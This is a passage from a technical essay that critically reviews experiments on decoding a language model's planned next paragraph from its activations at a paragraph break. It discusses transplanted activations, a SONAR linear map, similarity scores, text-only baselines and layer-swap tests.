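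The decoded paragraphs are often repetitive. In one of the 2025 paper's randomly chosen examples, the original paragraph was a company president's remarks about a new storage facility. The decoder wrote "We are looking forward to the opening of the new premises" twice. Another original was about identifying the triggers of one's migraines. The decoded version has the right subject, but three of its sentences recommend understanding, managing and preventing symptoms.

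Later work on SONAR's vectors offers a possible explanation. In *SONAR SAEs*, Pochinkov and Darmawan trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a large set, here about 64 out of 131,072. Many of these features seem to have a recognisable meaning, such as sentences that mention a cat, although the same language model wrote and tested the published descriptions, so they need some caution. If a paragraph's vector is roughly a sum of such features, then averaging over possible paragraphs keeps only the features they all share at full strength. Migraine would stay at full strength, while medication and sleep would each drop to half. A decoder that gets this same vector at every word, and has little besides the subject to go on, could easily keep returning to the subject.

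Some failures introduce wrong details rather than repetition. For an original about the 2015 CDI Poetry Conference in Toronto, the decoder produced a "CDF International Conference on Poetry 2019" in Cologne, which was celebrating its 35th anniversary. Duquenne and colleagues warn that SONAR's decoder can supply information from what it has learned about language instead of from the vector. This may well be where the city and the anniversary came from.

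The course participants saw something similar when they tried to change "dog a bit dog b" into "dog a apple dog b" by adding the difference between the vectors for "apple" and "bit" in that position. The decoder wrote "dog a likes dog b", with a verb where English needs one. They concluded that the decoder tends to produce valid text even from a corrupted vector, though not necessarily with the right meaning. So a fluent sentence from the TAE ParaScope doesn't show that the map predicted its content accurately.

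Mapping another model's activations into SONAR's space can work well when the content is already fixed. *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment* (Qiu, Duquenne and Schwenk, 2026) mapped a vision model's output this way, and the resulting vectors were competitive for finding videos that match a text. A mapping from Llama's activations has much more to average over, because Llama has yet to write the paragraph and could continue in many ways.

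Pochinkov and colleagues suspect that the squared-error loss causes much of the incoherence. They suggest training the map on the probability that SONAR's decoder gives to the true paragraph, or training the decoder further on imprecise vectors. With the first change, training would no longer reward the map for predicting an average that the decoder can't turn into sensible text. The second would probably make the output more fluent too, but it would train the decoder to fill gaps with likely details, and readers could no longer easily tell which details came from Llama's activations.

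## How close the decoded paragraphs come to the real ones

Both decoders can produce a fluent paragraph that has little to do with the one Llama wrote. To see how often this happens, Pochinkov and colleagues scored the decoded paragraphs on their similarity to the originals. They scored several other texts in the same way for comparison, because a similarity of 0.5 could be good or poor depending on what Llama scores without the activations and what it scores with the whole document as context.

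### The texts for comparison

The lowest baseline is the text Llama generates from the empty context without a transplant. Any similarity between this text and the true paragraph is due to chance or to Llama's documents resembling one another.

The revealed-token baselines start the same way but add the first *K* tokens of the true paragraph, where *K* is 1, 5 or 10. An earlier post on the project gives the example of a heading in bold type, "Simple Recipe for an Organic One-Pot Pumpkin Soup". One revealed token gives Llama only the asterisks that start the bold type. Five tokens give it "Simple Recipe for an", and it has to guess the dish. The researchers excluded paragraphs where the revealed tokens made up more than half of the text, so a paragraph needs at least 20 tokens to count in the ten-token baseline.

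In regeneration, Llama gets the original prompt and all the paragraphs before the break, and writes the next paragraph again at the same temperature, 0.3. The new version differs from the original only because Llama picks its words partly at random, so the similarity between the two gives the ceiling that the 2024 experiment lacked.

The researchers also used SONAR to encode the true paragraph and decode it again. This involves no prediction, so any loss comes from the autoencoder. That loss limits how closely the TAE ParaScope can match the true paragraph, but it doesn't limit the transplant.

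### Three ways to score a match

Cosine similarity is one minus the cosine distance used in the 2024 experiment. This time the vectors came from Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small open text-embedding model from Alibaba.

BLEURT is a model that predicts how highly a person would rate the match between a candidate text and a reference. Its developers trained it mainly on human ratings of translations, which should keep every fact of the original. That makes it a strict measure for this task, because two good paragraphs about migraine triggers may have few facts in common.

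The third measure is a rubric, a set of scales with a description for each score. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, compared each text with the original, gave brief reasons, and then chose the scores. These are the scales for subject and detail, slightly shortened:

| Score | Subject | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Nothing to compare | No details in either text |
| 0 | Unrelated, such as corporate law and particle physics | Completely different details |
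| 1 | Vaguely similar fields, such as biology and physics | Basic shared details without specifics |
| 2 | Related domains, such as history and archaeology | Shared details with some supporting facts |
| 3 | Same subject, such as the ancient Maya | Matching precise, quantitative or technical details |
| 4 | Identical focus, such as ancient Mayan architecture | (not on this scale) |

A similar scale from −1 to 4 covers entities (the people, places and organisations in the text), and one from 0 to 3 covers coherence. Some scores are easier to get than they may sound. A paragraph about sleep could well get a 2 for subject when the original is about migraines, because both concern health. On the entity scale, a text gets a 1 for naming a different city from the one in the original.

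### The scores

The table gives the mean cosine similarity, the mean BLEURT score, and the share of paragraphs that scored 2 or higher on the rubric. A dash means that the paper doesn't state the number.

| Text | Cosine similarity | BLEURT | Related subject or closer | Moderate detail or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty context | 0.20 | 0.19 | 4% | – |
| Continuation ParaScope (transplant) | 0.43 | 0.36 | 43% | 15% |
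| Five revealed tokens | 0.50 | 0.40 | – | 17% |
| Ten revealed tokens | – | – | 51% | – |
| TAE ParaScope (linear map) | 0.55 | 0.40 | 76% | 3% |
| Regeneration | 0.82 | 0.62 | 99% | 79% |
| SONAR encoding and decoding | 0.94 | – | – | – |

Both decoders do far better than the empty context and far worse than regeneration. In cosine similarity, the transplant covers 37% of the gap between the empty context and regeneration, five revealed tokens cover 48%, and the map covers 56%. On BLEURT, the transplant covers 40%, and the map and the five tokens each cover a little under half. The map falls short mostly because the vectors it predicts are imprecise, and SONAR itself accounts for little of the shortfall.

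The map does best on subject, with 76% of its paragraphs at least in a related domain. In the table, this is much higher than the 51% for ten revealed tokens, but that 51% looks wrong. The earlier post reports almost the same figure for ten tokens, 51.3%, but 55.3% for five. Ten tokens include the first five, so they should make the subject easier to guess.

At the looser threshold of 1, ten tokens do score much higher, with 84.0% against 62.2%. Together, these figures mean that a third of the ten-token texts scored exactly 1, compared with between 5% and 10% for five tokens and for both decoders. The length rule gives the two baselines somewhat different sets of paragraphs, but I find it hard to see how that could produce such a pattern. I would suspect a copying error, except that the same number appears in both places.

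 Until someone recomputes the figure, it is safer to conclude only that the map beats five revealed tokens on subject.

The methods rank differently on detail. The map (57%), five tokens (55%) and the transplant (52%) reach the lowest level, basic shared details without specifics, about equally often. One level up, the map drops to 3%, compared with 15% for the transplant and 17% for five tokens. Regeneration reaches this level only 79% of the time, so about a fifth of the original paragraphs contain details that Llama itself doesn't reproduce on a second attempt.

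The earlier post also rates 53.0% of the transplanted texts as mostly coherent or better, compared with 1.9% of the map's texts, 50.2% of those written with ten revealed tokens, and 81.2% of the regenerated texts. These scores depend mainly on which model does the writing. Llama writes the transplanted text one token at a time, as usual, whereas SONAR's decoder works from a vector unlike those it was trained on. The difference in coherence is therefore weak evidence of how much information the break contains.

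### Why the decoders fail differently

When the map produces a paragraph on a related subject, the details almost never match. Assuming that paragraphs sharing moderate detail with the real ones also have related subjects, only about 4% of the map's paragraphs on related subjects (3 out of 76) share that much detail. The figure is about 35% for the transplant (15 out of 43) and about 80% for regeneration. Pochinkov and colleagues had the same impression from reading the outputs, that the transplant often misses completely but can also be quite accurate.

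The averaging described in the previous section would explain the map's results, since it preserves the subject and blurs the details. The transplant doesn't average. Llama writes one word at a time, and each word limits what can follow. Once it has written "sleep", for example, the rest of the paragraph will be about sleep, whether or not the activations at the break indicated that subject.

The transplant has another advantage on detail that doesn't come from the break. Llama wrote the original paragraph, so if it arrives at the same subject again, it will tend to mention the same facts. The opening words in the five-token baseline contain hardly any details, yet 17% of the texts Llama writes from them share moderate detail with the original. So the transplant's 15% doesn't show that the break held those details, because it may have held only the subject and Llama may have supplied the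 rest. SONAR's decoder is a different model with different training, so it would be less likely to supply the same facts.

In the earlier post, 19.7% of the map's paragraphs contain related entities or closer matches, against 6.4% of the transplant's, which doesn't fit a simple contrast between a vague map and a specific transplant. Perhaps the details that the transplant shares with the original are mostly general ones, such as common health advice, which need no names. The map can also score higher on entities by producing names that are wrong but of the right kind.

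The two decoders do well on some of the same paragraphs. Their scores have a Kendall correlation of 0.43, which means that, ignoring ties, when the map did better on one paragraph than on another, the transplant did too about 72% of the time. Some of this agreement probably comes from paragraphs that are easy to predict by any method. The remaining disagreement suggests that using both decoders would recover more than using either one.

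### Migraines and a poetry conference

One original paragraph printed in the paper ends an article about migraines. It begins "Understanding your migraine triggers is the first step" and says that managing them can make attacks rarer and milder. The map's version begins "Understanding your migraine disorders" and is also about migraines, but it never mentions triggers.

The transplanted text begins "Understanding the importance of sleep" and is about sleep throughout. Its first word is correct, as expected after copying the final layer. Like the real paragraph, it is a closing piece of health advice that urges the reader to take a "first step". The word "Understanding" could introduce almost any topic, so the activations at the break probably carried some information about health or advice, though with one example this could be a coincidence. Five revealed tokens would have done better here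 because they include the word "migraine".

The other original describes the 2015 CDI Poetry Conference in Toronto, with the dates in May, an attendance of over 200 and the names of several guests. The map's version, the invented conference in Cologne, keeps the subject. The transplanted text begins "The [Year] conference, held on [Date] at [Location]" and continues with blanks for the field, the speakers and the number of delegates. It follows the form of the original almost item by item but has none of its content and doesn't mention poetry.

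Llama's own documents sometimes contain blanks too. Another of the printed originals quotes a company president called "[Name]". For someone monitoring a model, a blank is arguably better than the map's "Cologne", because it makes the missing information obvious. Revealing five tokens would probably not have helped much with this paragraph. Llama splits a year into several tokens, so the five would end somewhere in "The 2015 CDI", before the word "Poetry".

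Pochinkov and colleagues printed five randomly chosen examples, and none of the transplanted texts names the right subject. In one example, the original and the transplanted text both begin "In conclusion, the concept of", but one continues with meritocracy and the other with nothingness. The five examples include none of the transplant's close matches, but if close matches make up 15% of all cases, a random set of five has a 44% chance of containing none.

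### What "equivalent to five tokens" means

The paper reports that the decoders recover information equivalent to five or more tokens of future text, and its discussion compares this to a limited "lookahead" of 5 to 10 tokens. The experiment doesn't show that the model represents the next five or ten tokens and nothing after them, though that wording could suggest it.

A decoded paragraph is about as similar to the original as a paragraph that Llama writes from the original's first five tokens. This comparison gives a rough measure of how much information the break encodes, but it doesn't show which part of the paragraph that information is about. The decoded text would score about this well if the break encoded exactly the next five tokens, but it could get the same score if the break encoded only that the paragraph will discuss migraines at some point, without any of its wording.

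How much five tokens reveal also varies from one paragraph to the next. Five tokens of the migraine paragraph reveal its subject, but five tokens of the paragraph on meritocracy, "In conclusion, the concept", reveal only that the document is ending. On average, five tokens cover almost half the distance in cosine similarity between the empty context and regeneration, although they are a small part of a typical paragraph. Giving Llama more than about 20 tokens, even 100, makes no substantial difference. The scale is therefore useful only for small amounts of information, and it can't distinguish a decoder that conveys as much as 20 tokens from one that conveys as much as 100.

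The map beats the five-token baseline on subject but does much worse on moderate detail, so it seems to recover the general topic rather than the opening words. The transplant scores below the baseline on nearly everything, so we can't rule out that it mostly passes on the next few words.

Comparing the map with revealed tokens isn't entirely fair, however. The map learned typical continuations from Llama's own documents, while the baseline relies on Llama to continue a fragment without the surrounding document. A map trained to predict SONAR vectors from the first five tokens might score higher than the current baseline. The comparisons also leave out a decoder that uses only the text before the break. *Using Base-LCM to Monitor LLMs* reports an average similarity of 0.53 for a predictor of this kind, but it measures similarity between SONAR vectors, so the figure isn't comparable with the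 map's 0.55.

The equivalence also changes with the measure:

| Measure | Transplant | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Somewhat below five tokens | Somewhat above five tokens |
| BLEURT | Somewhat below five tokens | About five tokens |
| Related subject or closer | Below five tokens | Well above five tokens |
| Entities of a similar category or closer | Below five tokens | Between five and ten tokens |
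| Moderate detail or better | Slightly below five tokens | Far below five tokens |

### Opening words and the embedding models

Text-embedding models are biased towards opening words, which affects these comparisons too. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, inserted irrelevant text into documents and measured how much the vectors changed. An insertion at the beginning reduced the cosine similarity to the original by up to 12.3% more than one at the end. The first sentence still had the most influence after the researchers shuffled the sentences, so writers' habit of putting important things first doesn't fully explain the bias.

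Newer models have the same bias. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) tested how well six embedding models find a passage when given a question about its beginning, middle or end. The passages came from FineWeb-Edu, the collection that Pochinkov and colleagues used for their writing prompts. Only NV-embed-v2 did as well with questions about the end as with questions about the beginning. *PosIR* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, and also found that most favour the beginning. The bias grew with document length, so it may be fairly mild for single paragraphs.

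If the researchers included the revealed tokens when scoring the baseline texts, as the rule about exposing half the text suggests, then every five-token text starts with exactly the right words. This would give it an advantage over a decoded paragraph, whose opening has to be predicted, and the cosine figures would somewhat understate how well the decoders do. Computing the similarity without the first five tokens of every text would show by how much.

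Pochinkov and colleagues repeated the comparison with all-mpnet-base-v2, the embedding model from 2024. The map scored 0.51, five tokens 0.44 and the transplant 0.33, while regeneration stayed at 0.82. The order is the same as with Qwen3, but the transplant falls further behind. The standard deviation is 0.20 for both decoders, so the transplant must still have come closer than the map on many paragraphs.

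Both experiments used the same embedding model, so we can compare the transplant's 0.33 with its mean similarity of 0.786 in the earlier one. The earlier experiment used Gemma 2 9B, which is larger than Llama 3.2 3B and may store more at the break, but its texts were also much easier to guess. Two revealed tokens gave a mean similarity of 0.697 in 2024, far higher than five tokens gave in 2025. Much of the transplant's apparent success in the first experiment probably came from its twenty simple topics.

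### A single small model as judge

All the rubric scores come from GPT-4o-mini. According to the earlier post, Pochinkov adjusted the scoring procedure until the results mostly matched his own intuitions. That is a reasonable way to develop a rubric, but a weaker check than comparing the scores with independent human ratings. The scores do separate very different texts from very similar ones. GPT-4o-mini rated 4% of the texts from the empty context as having a related subject, compared with 99% of the regenerated ones. The decoded paragraphs lie between these extremes, where the scores are harder to assign.

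A judge can be consistent and still disagree with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people and two small open models rate 300 answers. Each model rated every answer three times and gave identical scores in more than 92% of cases, but the models' scores correlated with the human ratings at only 0.28 and 0.34. The people agreed with one another almost perfectly. The study did not test GPT-4o-mini as a judge, and rating answers is a different task from comparing two paragraphs, so GPT-4o-mini's scores here may agree with people much more closely.

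Other judges are less consistent. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that a model's repeated ratings often differed, and that how much they differed depended on which quality it was rating. Such random variation would mostly make the decoders and baselines look more alike than they are. A tendency to score vague or repetitive text too low would be more serious, because it would especially affect the map.

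Agreement between model judges and people also depends on the number of possible grades. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that it was about 20 percentage points higher with two grades than with three, even for judges as strong as GPT-5. The scales here have four to six. Reporting only the share of paragraphs above a threshold helps, because confusing a 3 with a 4 then makes no difference, but the judge still has to separate a 1 from a 2.

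The map's detail score depends almost entirely on that boundary. Some 57% of its paragraphs scored at least 1 and only 3% scored at least 2, so more than half got exactly 1. The low score is plausible given how the printed examples read, but a slightly more generous judge could have moved many of those paragraphs up to 2 and raised the 3% considerably.

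## What the preceding text alone would predict

Someone who has read an article's title and latest paragraph can often guess what the next paragraph will be about. We learn little about Llama from a decoder that reads its activations unless the decoder does better than such a guess. Pochinkov and colleagues don't report this comparison, because their empty-context and revealed-token baselines both leave out the title and everything else before the break.

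So far, text embeddings have served as a measure of similarity and, in SONAR's case, as the linear map's target. They could also provide the missing comparison if a second predictor were given an embedding of the preceding text instead of Llama's activations.

### Why the activations can't hold more than the text

Let *C* be all the text in Llama's context up to the break, including the prompt. Let *A* be the activations at the break and *Y* the next paragraph.

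1. Llama computes *A* from *C* by a fixed procedure, so the same context always gives the same activations.
2. Llama picks the words of *Y* partly at random, but only after it has computed *A*, so these random choices can't affect *A*.
3. Anyone who knows *C* therefore learns nothing new about *Y* from *A*.

Information theory measures how much one variable reveals about another as their mutual information, *I*. Step 3 implies that

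*I*(*A*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*C*; *Y*)

This is the data-processing inequality. Processing can lose information about *Y*, but it can't add any.

Regeneration's much higher similarity scores show that Llama itself can predict the next paragraph better from the preceding text than the linear map can from the activations at one token.

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. In theory the messages reveal the enemy's plans, because enough computation would decrypt them, but a reader who can't decrypt them learns nothing. To account for this, the paper restricts the reader to a chosen set of predictors, 𝒱, such as all linear maps. The uncertainty about *Y* that remains after seeing some input *X* is the average loss of the best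 predictor in the set:

*H*(*Y* | *X*) = min over *f* in 𝒱 of the average of −log *f*[*x*](*y*)

Here *f*[*x*](*y*) is the probability that the predictor *f*, given the input *x*, assigns to the true outcome *y*. The usable information is the amount by which the input reduces this uncertainty:

*I*(*X* → *Y*) = *H*(*Y* | no input) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

If 𝒱 contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If 𝒱 is smaller, processing can increase usable information. For example, decrypting a message adds no mutual information but makes the message far more useful to an ordinary reader. Llama's layers may similarly make the information in the text before a break easier to use. A successful decoder can show at most that they do, and only if it is compared with an equally limited predictor that starts from the text.

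Xu and colleagues also prove that for linear maps with a squared-error loss, usable information equals the share of variance explained times the total variance. The 22% of variance that the linear map explained is therefore an estimate of the usable information in Llama's activations, but we don't have the corresponding figure for the text.

No baseline that uses only the preceding text will have exactly the same limits as the linear map from Llama's activations. That map has 72 times as many inputs as a SONAR vector has dimensions, and SONAR's encoder is a large network that has already processed the text. If a linear map from SONAR vectors of the preceding text did as well as the one from Llama's activations, we could conclude that Llama makes the next paragraph no easier to predict than an ordinary embedding model does. If it did worse, the reason might be that the embedding lost information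 that was plain in the text.

### What the prompts give away

In the 2024 experiment, the prompt named the topic of the second paragraph. A simple program could have copied that topic into a few stock sentences, and many of its paragraphs would probably have been close to the originals. The baselines in that experiment didn't have the prompt, so we can't tell from their poor scores how well copying the topic would have worked.

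The 2025 prompts are less direct, but they include a title. A title usually identifies a document's subject, and nearly all paragraphs of an article about migraines are about migraines. A decoder that extracted only the document's subject would often match the next paragraph's subject but rarely its details. The linear map similarly scores high on subject and very low on detail.

But the title can't explain everything in the map's output. One of the printed originals begins "In the meantime, startups and investors are already taking steps" and goes on to discuss new rules for crowdfunding. The map's version begins "In the meantime, the new rules on investing". A title is unlikely to suggest "In the meantime". That phrase may come from Llama's prediction of the next token, which the map can read from the final layer. The rules had presumably come up in the previous paragraph. If so, the map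 could have produced its version without any information about the next paragraph beyond its first few words.

### Controls for the subject and the wording

The most direct control would be a second linear map that predicts the next paragraph from the preceding text alone. Pochinkov and colleagues already have the prompts, the documents and the paragraphs' SONAR vectors. They could train this map on the same 100,000 examples to predict the next paragraph's vector from those of the prompt and the preceding paragraph, then decode and score its predictions as before. Adding Llama's next-token probabilities to its inputs would show how much of the advantage of the map from activations, if any, comes from information about the next paragraph's opening words.

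A text-only baseline must use all the text that the activations depend on. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to act or stay silent, shows why. Before the model had written any reasoning, probes on its activations predicted the decision only a little better than a classifier based on word counts from the prompt. After the reasoning, the probes did much better than the classifier, and the paper infers that the model had come to represent more about the decision. But the classifier apparently still used only the prompt, while the activations also depended on the reasoning, so a classifier given the reasoning too might have done as well as the probes.

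A second control, which needs no training, is to compare each decoded paragraph with both the true next paragraph and another paragraph from the same document. If it is about equally similar to both, the decoder has recovered the document's subject and style but little that is specific to the next paragraph. The two comparison paragraphs should be of the same kind, because a heading differs from a full paragraph in ways unrelated to content.

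The third is to repeat the whole procedure on an untrained copy of Llama's network, with random weights. Its activations still depend on the words in the context, so any success in decoding them comes from those words and the decoder's own training.

A team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, ran this kind of control on classifiers of genre, such as narrative, code or speech. They trained the classifiers on the activations of the open model Mistral 7B Instruct, averaged over each passage. The best classifiers reached an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 98% on one dataset and 71% on another. Classifiers trained on a copy of the network with random weights did worse but still beat chance, and the team found the gap surprisingly small. They concluded that the classifiers relied more on spurious correlations than on meaning. Such correlations are easy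 to find for genre, because code and fables use different words.

The same team also ran the prediction experiments mentioned earlier, in which networks tended to give much the same output whatever the input. The networks tried to predict the activations of Mistral's 20-token continuation from those of the 100-token extract before it. When the team used sentence embeddings instead of activations as both input and target, a single-layer network's predictions weakly matched the right continuations. That network predicted from text alone, but because its target had also changed, we can't tell from the two results whether text or activations predict better. The team also judged the predictions from heatmaps, a method they later suspected was unreliable.

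### An invented example

Suppose that someone ran these controls on the paragraph data and got the following results. All the numbers are invented.

| Input to the linear map | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Activations of an untrained model | 5% |
| Embeddings of the prompt and the last paragraph | 15% |
| Llama's activations | 20% |
| The embeddings and Llama's activations together | 23% |

Llama's activations would explain 20% of the variance, the text embeddings alone would explain 15%, and a method with no trained language model would explain 5%. The last row combines the activations and embeddings because they may contain different information. Adding the activations to the embeddings would raise the figure by 8 points, and adding the embeddings to the activations would raise it by 3. Either input alone would explain the other 12 points of the combined 23%.

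*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the name "usable conditional information" for what one variable contributes beyond another. With *T* for the text embeddings, it is

*I*(*A* → *Y* | *T*) = *H*(*Y* | *T*) − *H*(*Y* | *T*, *A*)

which corresponds to the 8 points here. A result like this would be good evidence that Llama's processing makes part of the next paragraph easier to read. If the embeddings had reached 20% by themselves and the combination 21%, there would be almost nothing left to credit to Llama.

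Suppose also that the decoded paragraphs had an average similarity of 0.50 to the true next paragraph, 0.46 to another paragraph of the same document and 0.20 to paragraphs of other documents. Their similarity to the true next paragraph would then be 0.30 higher than their similarity to paragraphs of other documents. Of that difference, 0.26 would come from matching the document as a whole, and only 0.04 from matching the next paragraph in particular.

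How much a probe appears to add can depend heavily on the baseline it is compared with. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a probe to predict which physics problems would lead a model into a tempting shortcut. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe beat a word-count classifier by 0.11. It beat a predictor fitted to the model's output uncertainty by only 0.033, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding activations to all the other predictors combined raised the score from 0.705 to 0.772, but the 95% interval for this gain just included zero.

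### A text baseline for stories

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did compare activations with embeddings of the same preceding text, for stories. Four open models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters, each wrote 500 stories from the prompt "Write a long story". Another language model then marked the main events, about twelve per story, and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters or in the outside world, with more than one label allowed. In a sample of 30 stories, a majority of three human annotators accepted 92% of the events.

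Linear probes predicted the labels of later events from the model's activations at the end of each event. For comparison, probes of the same kind predicted those labels from a Google embedding model's embeddings of the story so far. The embeddings did not include the prompt, but it was the same for every story and so couldn't have improved the predictions.

The scores below are average precisions for the next event. A score of 1 means that a probe ranks every event that has a label above every event that lacks it. The text column gives the best of five text predictors. For three of the models, the best was an embedding of only the last three sentences.

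| Model | Constant guess | Best text predictor | Activations | Share of the gain available from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.472 | 0.622 | 0.701 | 66% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.430 | 0.609 | 0.643 | 84% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.473 | 0.673 | 0.754 | 71% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.466 | 0.590 | 0.656 | 65% |

The activations gave better predictions than the text in every model, and their lead over the two main text predictors, which embedded the whole story so far, was statistically significant. But the text alone gives roughly two thirds or more of the activations' improvement over a constant guess.

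In every model, the activations predicted at least the next four events better than a constant guess did, and in Gemma the next nine. But they did significantly better than the text predictors only for the next event, and six events ahead, Gemma's activations scored slightly below the text predictors. Without the text baseline, the study would have appeared to show that models look several events ahead.

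Even a very simple baseline can match a probe at predicting individual words. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the token eight places ahead in general text, and the probes did no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies.

It is unclear how much of this applies to paragraph breaks. The labels in the story experiment are very broad, and the activations' advantage might be larger or smaller for a paragraph's content. The next event also starts only 344 characters after the last one ends, on average, so the activations may do better partly because they encode the next few words. Jung and colleagues add that a stronger text predictor might still match the activations. Even so, their result makes it unsafe to assume that the paragraph decoders would beat a text baseline by much.

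### Predicting a response from the prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tried to predict properties of an entire response from the activations at the prompt. They trained small networks on six of them:

- the length of the response
- the number of steps in a maths solution
- the animal that appears in a story
- the option the model picks in a multiple-choice question after explaining its reasoning
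- whether its answer to a hard question is correct
- whether it takes the right side on a factual claim

The probes for the last four beat random guessing, and the predictions for the first two correlated with the true values. Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan at least part of their response as soon as they have read the prompt.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because a complicated maths problem needs more steps and its complexity is visible in the text. The probes also worked on a second dataset for the same task, so they had not just learned the quirks of the first, though they could still have relied on cues common to both, like the length of a problem. The probes predicted response length far better than the models did when asked to estimate it. This shows that the models are poor at estimating, and a classifier that read only the prompt might also have beaten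 them.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a later study, provides the missing baseline for one of the six properties, whether the answer is correct. Activations predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points better than the best prompt-based predictor, which is within the noise. They did better at predicting whether a model would refuse to answer or make something up, beating a word-count classifier by 7.4 points. The paper argues that a model's activations must encode refusal because refusing is the model's own decision, whereas correctness depends on facts the model may not represent. The next paragraph is more like a refusal in this respect, because Llama determines what it contains. This gives some reason to expect Llama's activations to beat a text predictor, at least for content that is already determined by the break.

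Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, examined the animal task more closely in an appendix. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduces a new animal. They kept the stories with the four most common animals, usually 600 or more stories, and trained probes to predict the animal from the activations at the last token of the prompt. For Llama 3 8B, one of the models Dong and colleagues used, the F1 score was between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer but the first. Two of the Qwen 3 models came close to 0.6, and the others stayed below 0.5. The probe worked even in Llama's early layers, which suggests that much of the information it used was easy to find in the prompt.

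They then tested whether the activations at this token determine the animal. They paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, and copied the second prompt's last-token activations into the first at every layer. If the choice of animal depended on that token, the model should write the second prompt's animal. Every model did so in fewer than 10% of cases. In most cases the animal didn't change, although the copied activations had supplied the first word of the new sentence. Llama 3 8B switched more often than the other models.

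The experiment shows that information a probe can read at the last token of a prompt may have little influence on what the model writes. It doesn't include a text-only predictor, so it can't show directly that the probe relied on cues in the story's first sentence. But relying on those cues would explain both results. The first sentence was still there after the patch, so the model could use the same cues again. Hanna and Ameisen note that the model may also store the choice in several places, in which case changing one would have little effect.

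The patch is the same operation as the transplant at the paragraph break, except that the rest of the context stays in place. With the original prompt still available, the copied information about the animal had little effect on the model's output.

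## Where the information sits and how far ahead it reaches

The original transplant copies the break's activations at every layer, so its success doesn't show which layers matter or whether a neighbouring token would have worked as well. Pochinkov and colleagues tested both by varying the transplant, and trained another linear map to look for information about text beyond the next paragraph.

### Swapping layers between two topics

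The layer test used two prompts. Both asked for a paragraph about cleaning a house, but one then asked for a paragraph about polycystic kidney disease and the other for one about monster trucks. The researchers saved the activations at the break in both runs. They combined the activations from layers 1 to *K* of one run with those from the remaining layers, up to layer 42, of the other, and transplanted the combination into the empty context. They repeated this for each value of *K*, with each run in turn supplying the lower layers, and measured how similar the resulting texts were to the kidney paragraph and to the truck paragraph.

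When *K* is zero, all the activations might come from the truck run. As *K* rises, kidney activations replace them from the bottom layer up, and the text's subject should change when *K* passes the layers that determine it. Similarity changed by less than 0.05 up to about layer 25, by 0.15 to 0.25 between layers 25 and 35, and then jumped by about another 0.1 at the last layer.

The last jump comes from the first word, whose probabilities depend only on the final layer. While *K* moves through layers 25 to 35, the final layer always comes from the same run, so those probabilities stay the same. The change in the text over that range must come from later tokens attending to the break. This result is more informative than a full transplant because it shows that, for this pair of topics, the break passes on something about the subject besides the first word.

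The network may compute the subject much earlier than layers 25 to 35, because whatever layer 15 adds to the residual stream is normally still there at layer 30. The test only shows at which depths later tokens read the subject from the break.

The scoring also makes the numbers hard to interpret. The researchers generated many texts for each hybrid (the paper gives both 64 and 100) and compared only the best match with each reference, to measure the information available rather than the luck of one draw. But if 5% of the texts are about trucks, a set of 64 has a 96% chance of containing at least one, so a swap that raised the share from 5% to 95% would hardly change the best score. The first 25 layers may therefore influence a typical text more than the small changes in score would imply. Averaging the scores over all the texts would test this. The researchers also tested only one pair of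 topics, and others could give a different pattern.

### Other evidence about layers

For Llama, Pochinkov and colleagues took the linear map that predicts SONAR vectors and computed the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, for each attention and MLP block. The mean was 3.56 for attention blocks and 3.39 for MLP blocks, a difference of 5%. The standard deviations were about 0.4, so this is weak evidence that attention matters more. The map didn't use the first 16 layers, so the norms don't cover them.

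The norms may also depend more on how training started than on what it found. PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, by default draws the starting weights of a linear map at random from between −1/√*n* and 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of inputs. With 73,728 inputs, each block of 1,024 × 3,072 weights would start with a norm of

√(1024 × 3072 / (3 × 73,728)) ≈ 3.77

If the researchers used this default, the final norms are close to the starting ones. Training must still have changed the weights, because random blocks of this size would have almost identical norms. But it would be better to compare layers by training a separate map on each one and measuring how well it predicts.

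Jung and colleagues did something like this for the types of coming events in stories. For each model, they chose the layer whose activations gave the best predictions on a validation set:

| Model | Best layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 36 of 60 | 60% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 21 of 40 | 53% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 22 of 64 | 34% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 20 of 64 | 31% |

Pochinkov and colleagues conclude from the layer swaps that the most relevant activations lie 60% to 80% of the way through the network. Only Gemma 4 reaches the lower end of that range here. Both results could be right, because a layer where a probe can easily read the information may not be one where later tokens read it. Still, the 60% to 80% range probably shouldn't be applied to other models without testing them.

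### The tokens around the break

To find out when the information appears, Pochinkov and colleagues transplanted the tokens around the break in Gemma 2 9B one at a time, from ten before it to ten after it. For each position they generated 64 continuations from the empty context and compared them with both original paragraphs. In one example, the first paragraph was about blockchain and the second about ancient Mayan architecture:

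| Transplanted token | Similarity to the blockchain paragraph | Similarity to the architecture paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Before the break | 0.45–0.55 | 0.05–0.15 |
| The break | 0.20–0.30 | 0.50–0.60 |
| After the break | 0.10–0.20 | 0.70–0.80 |

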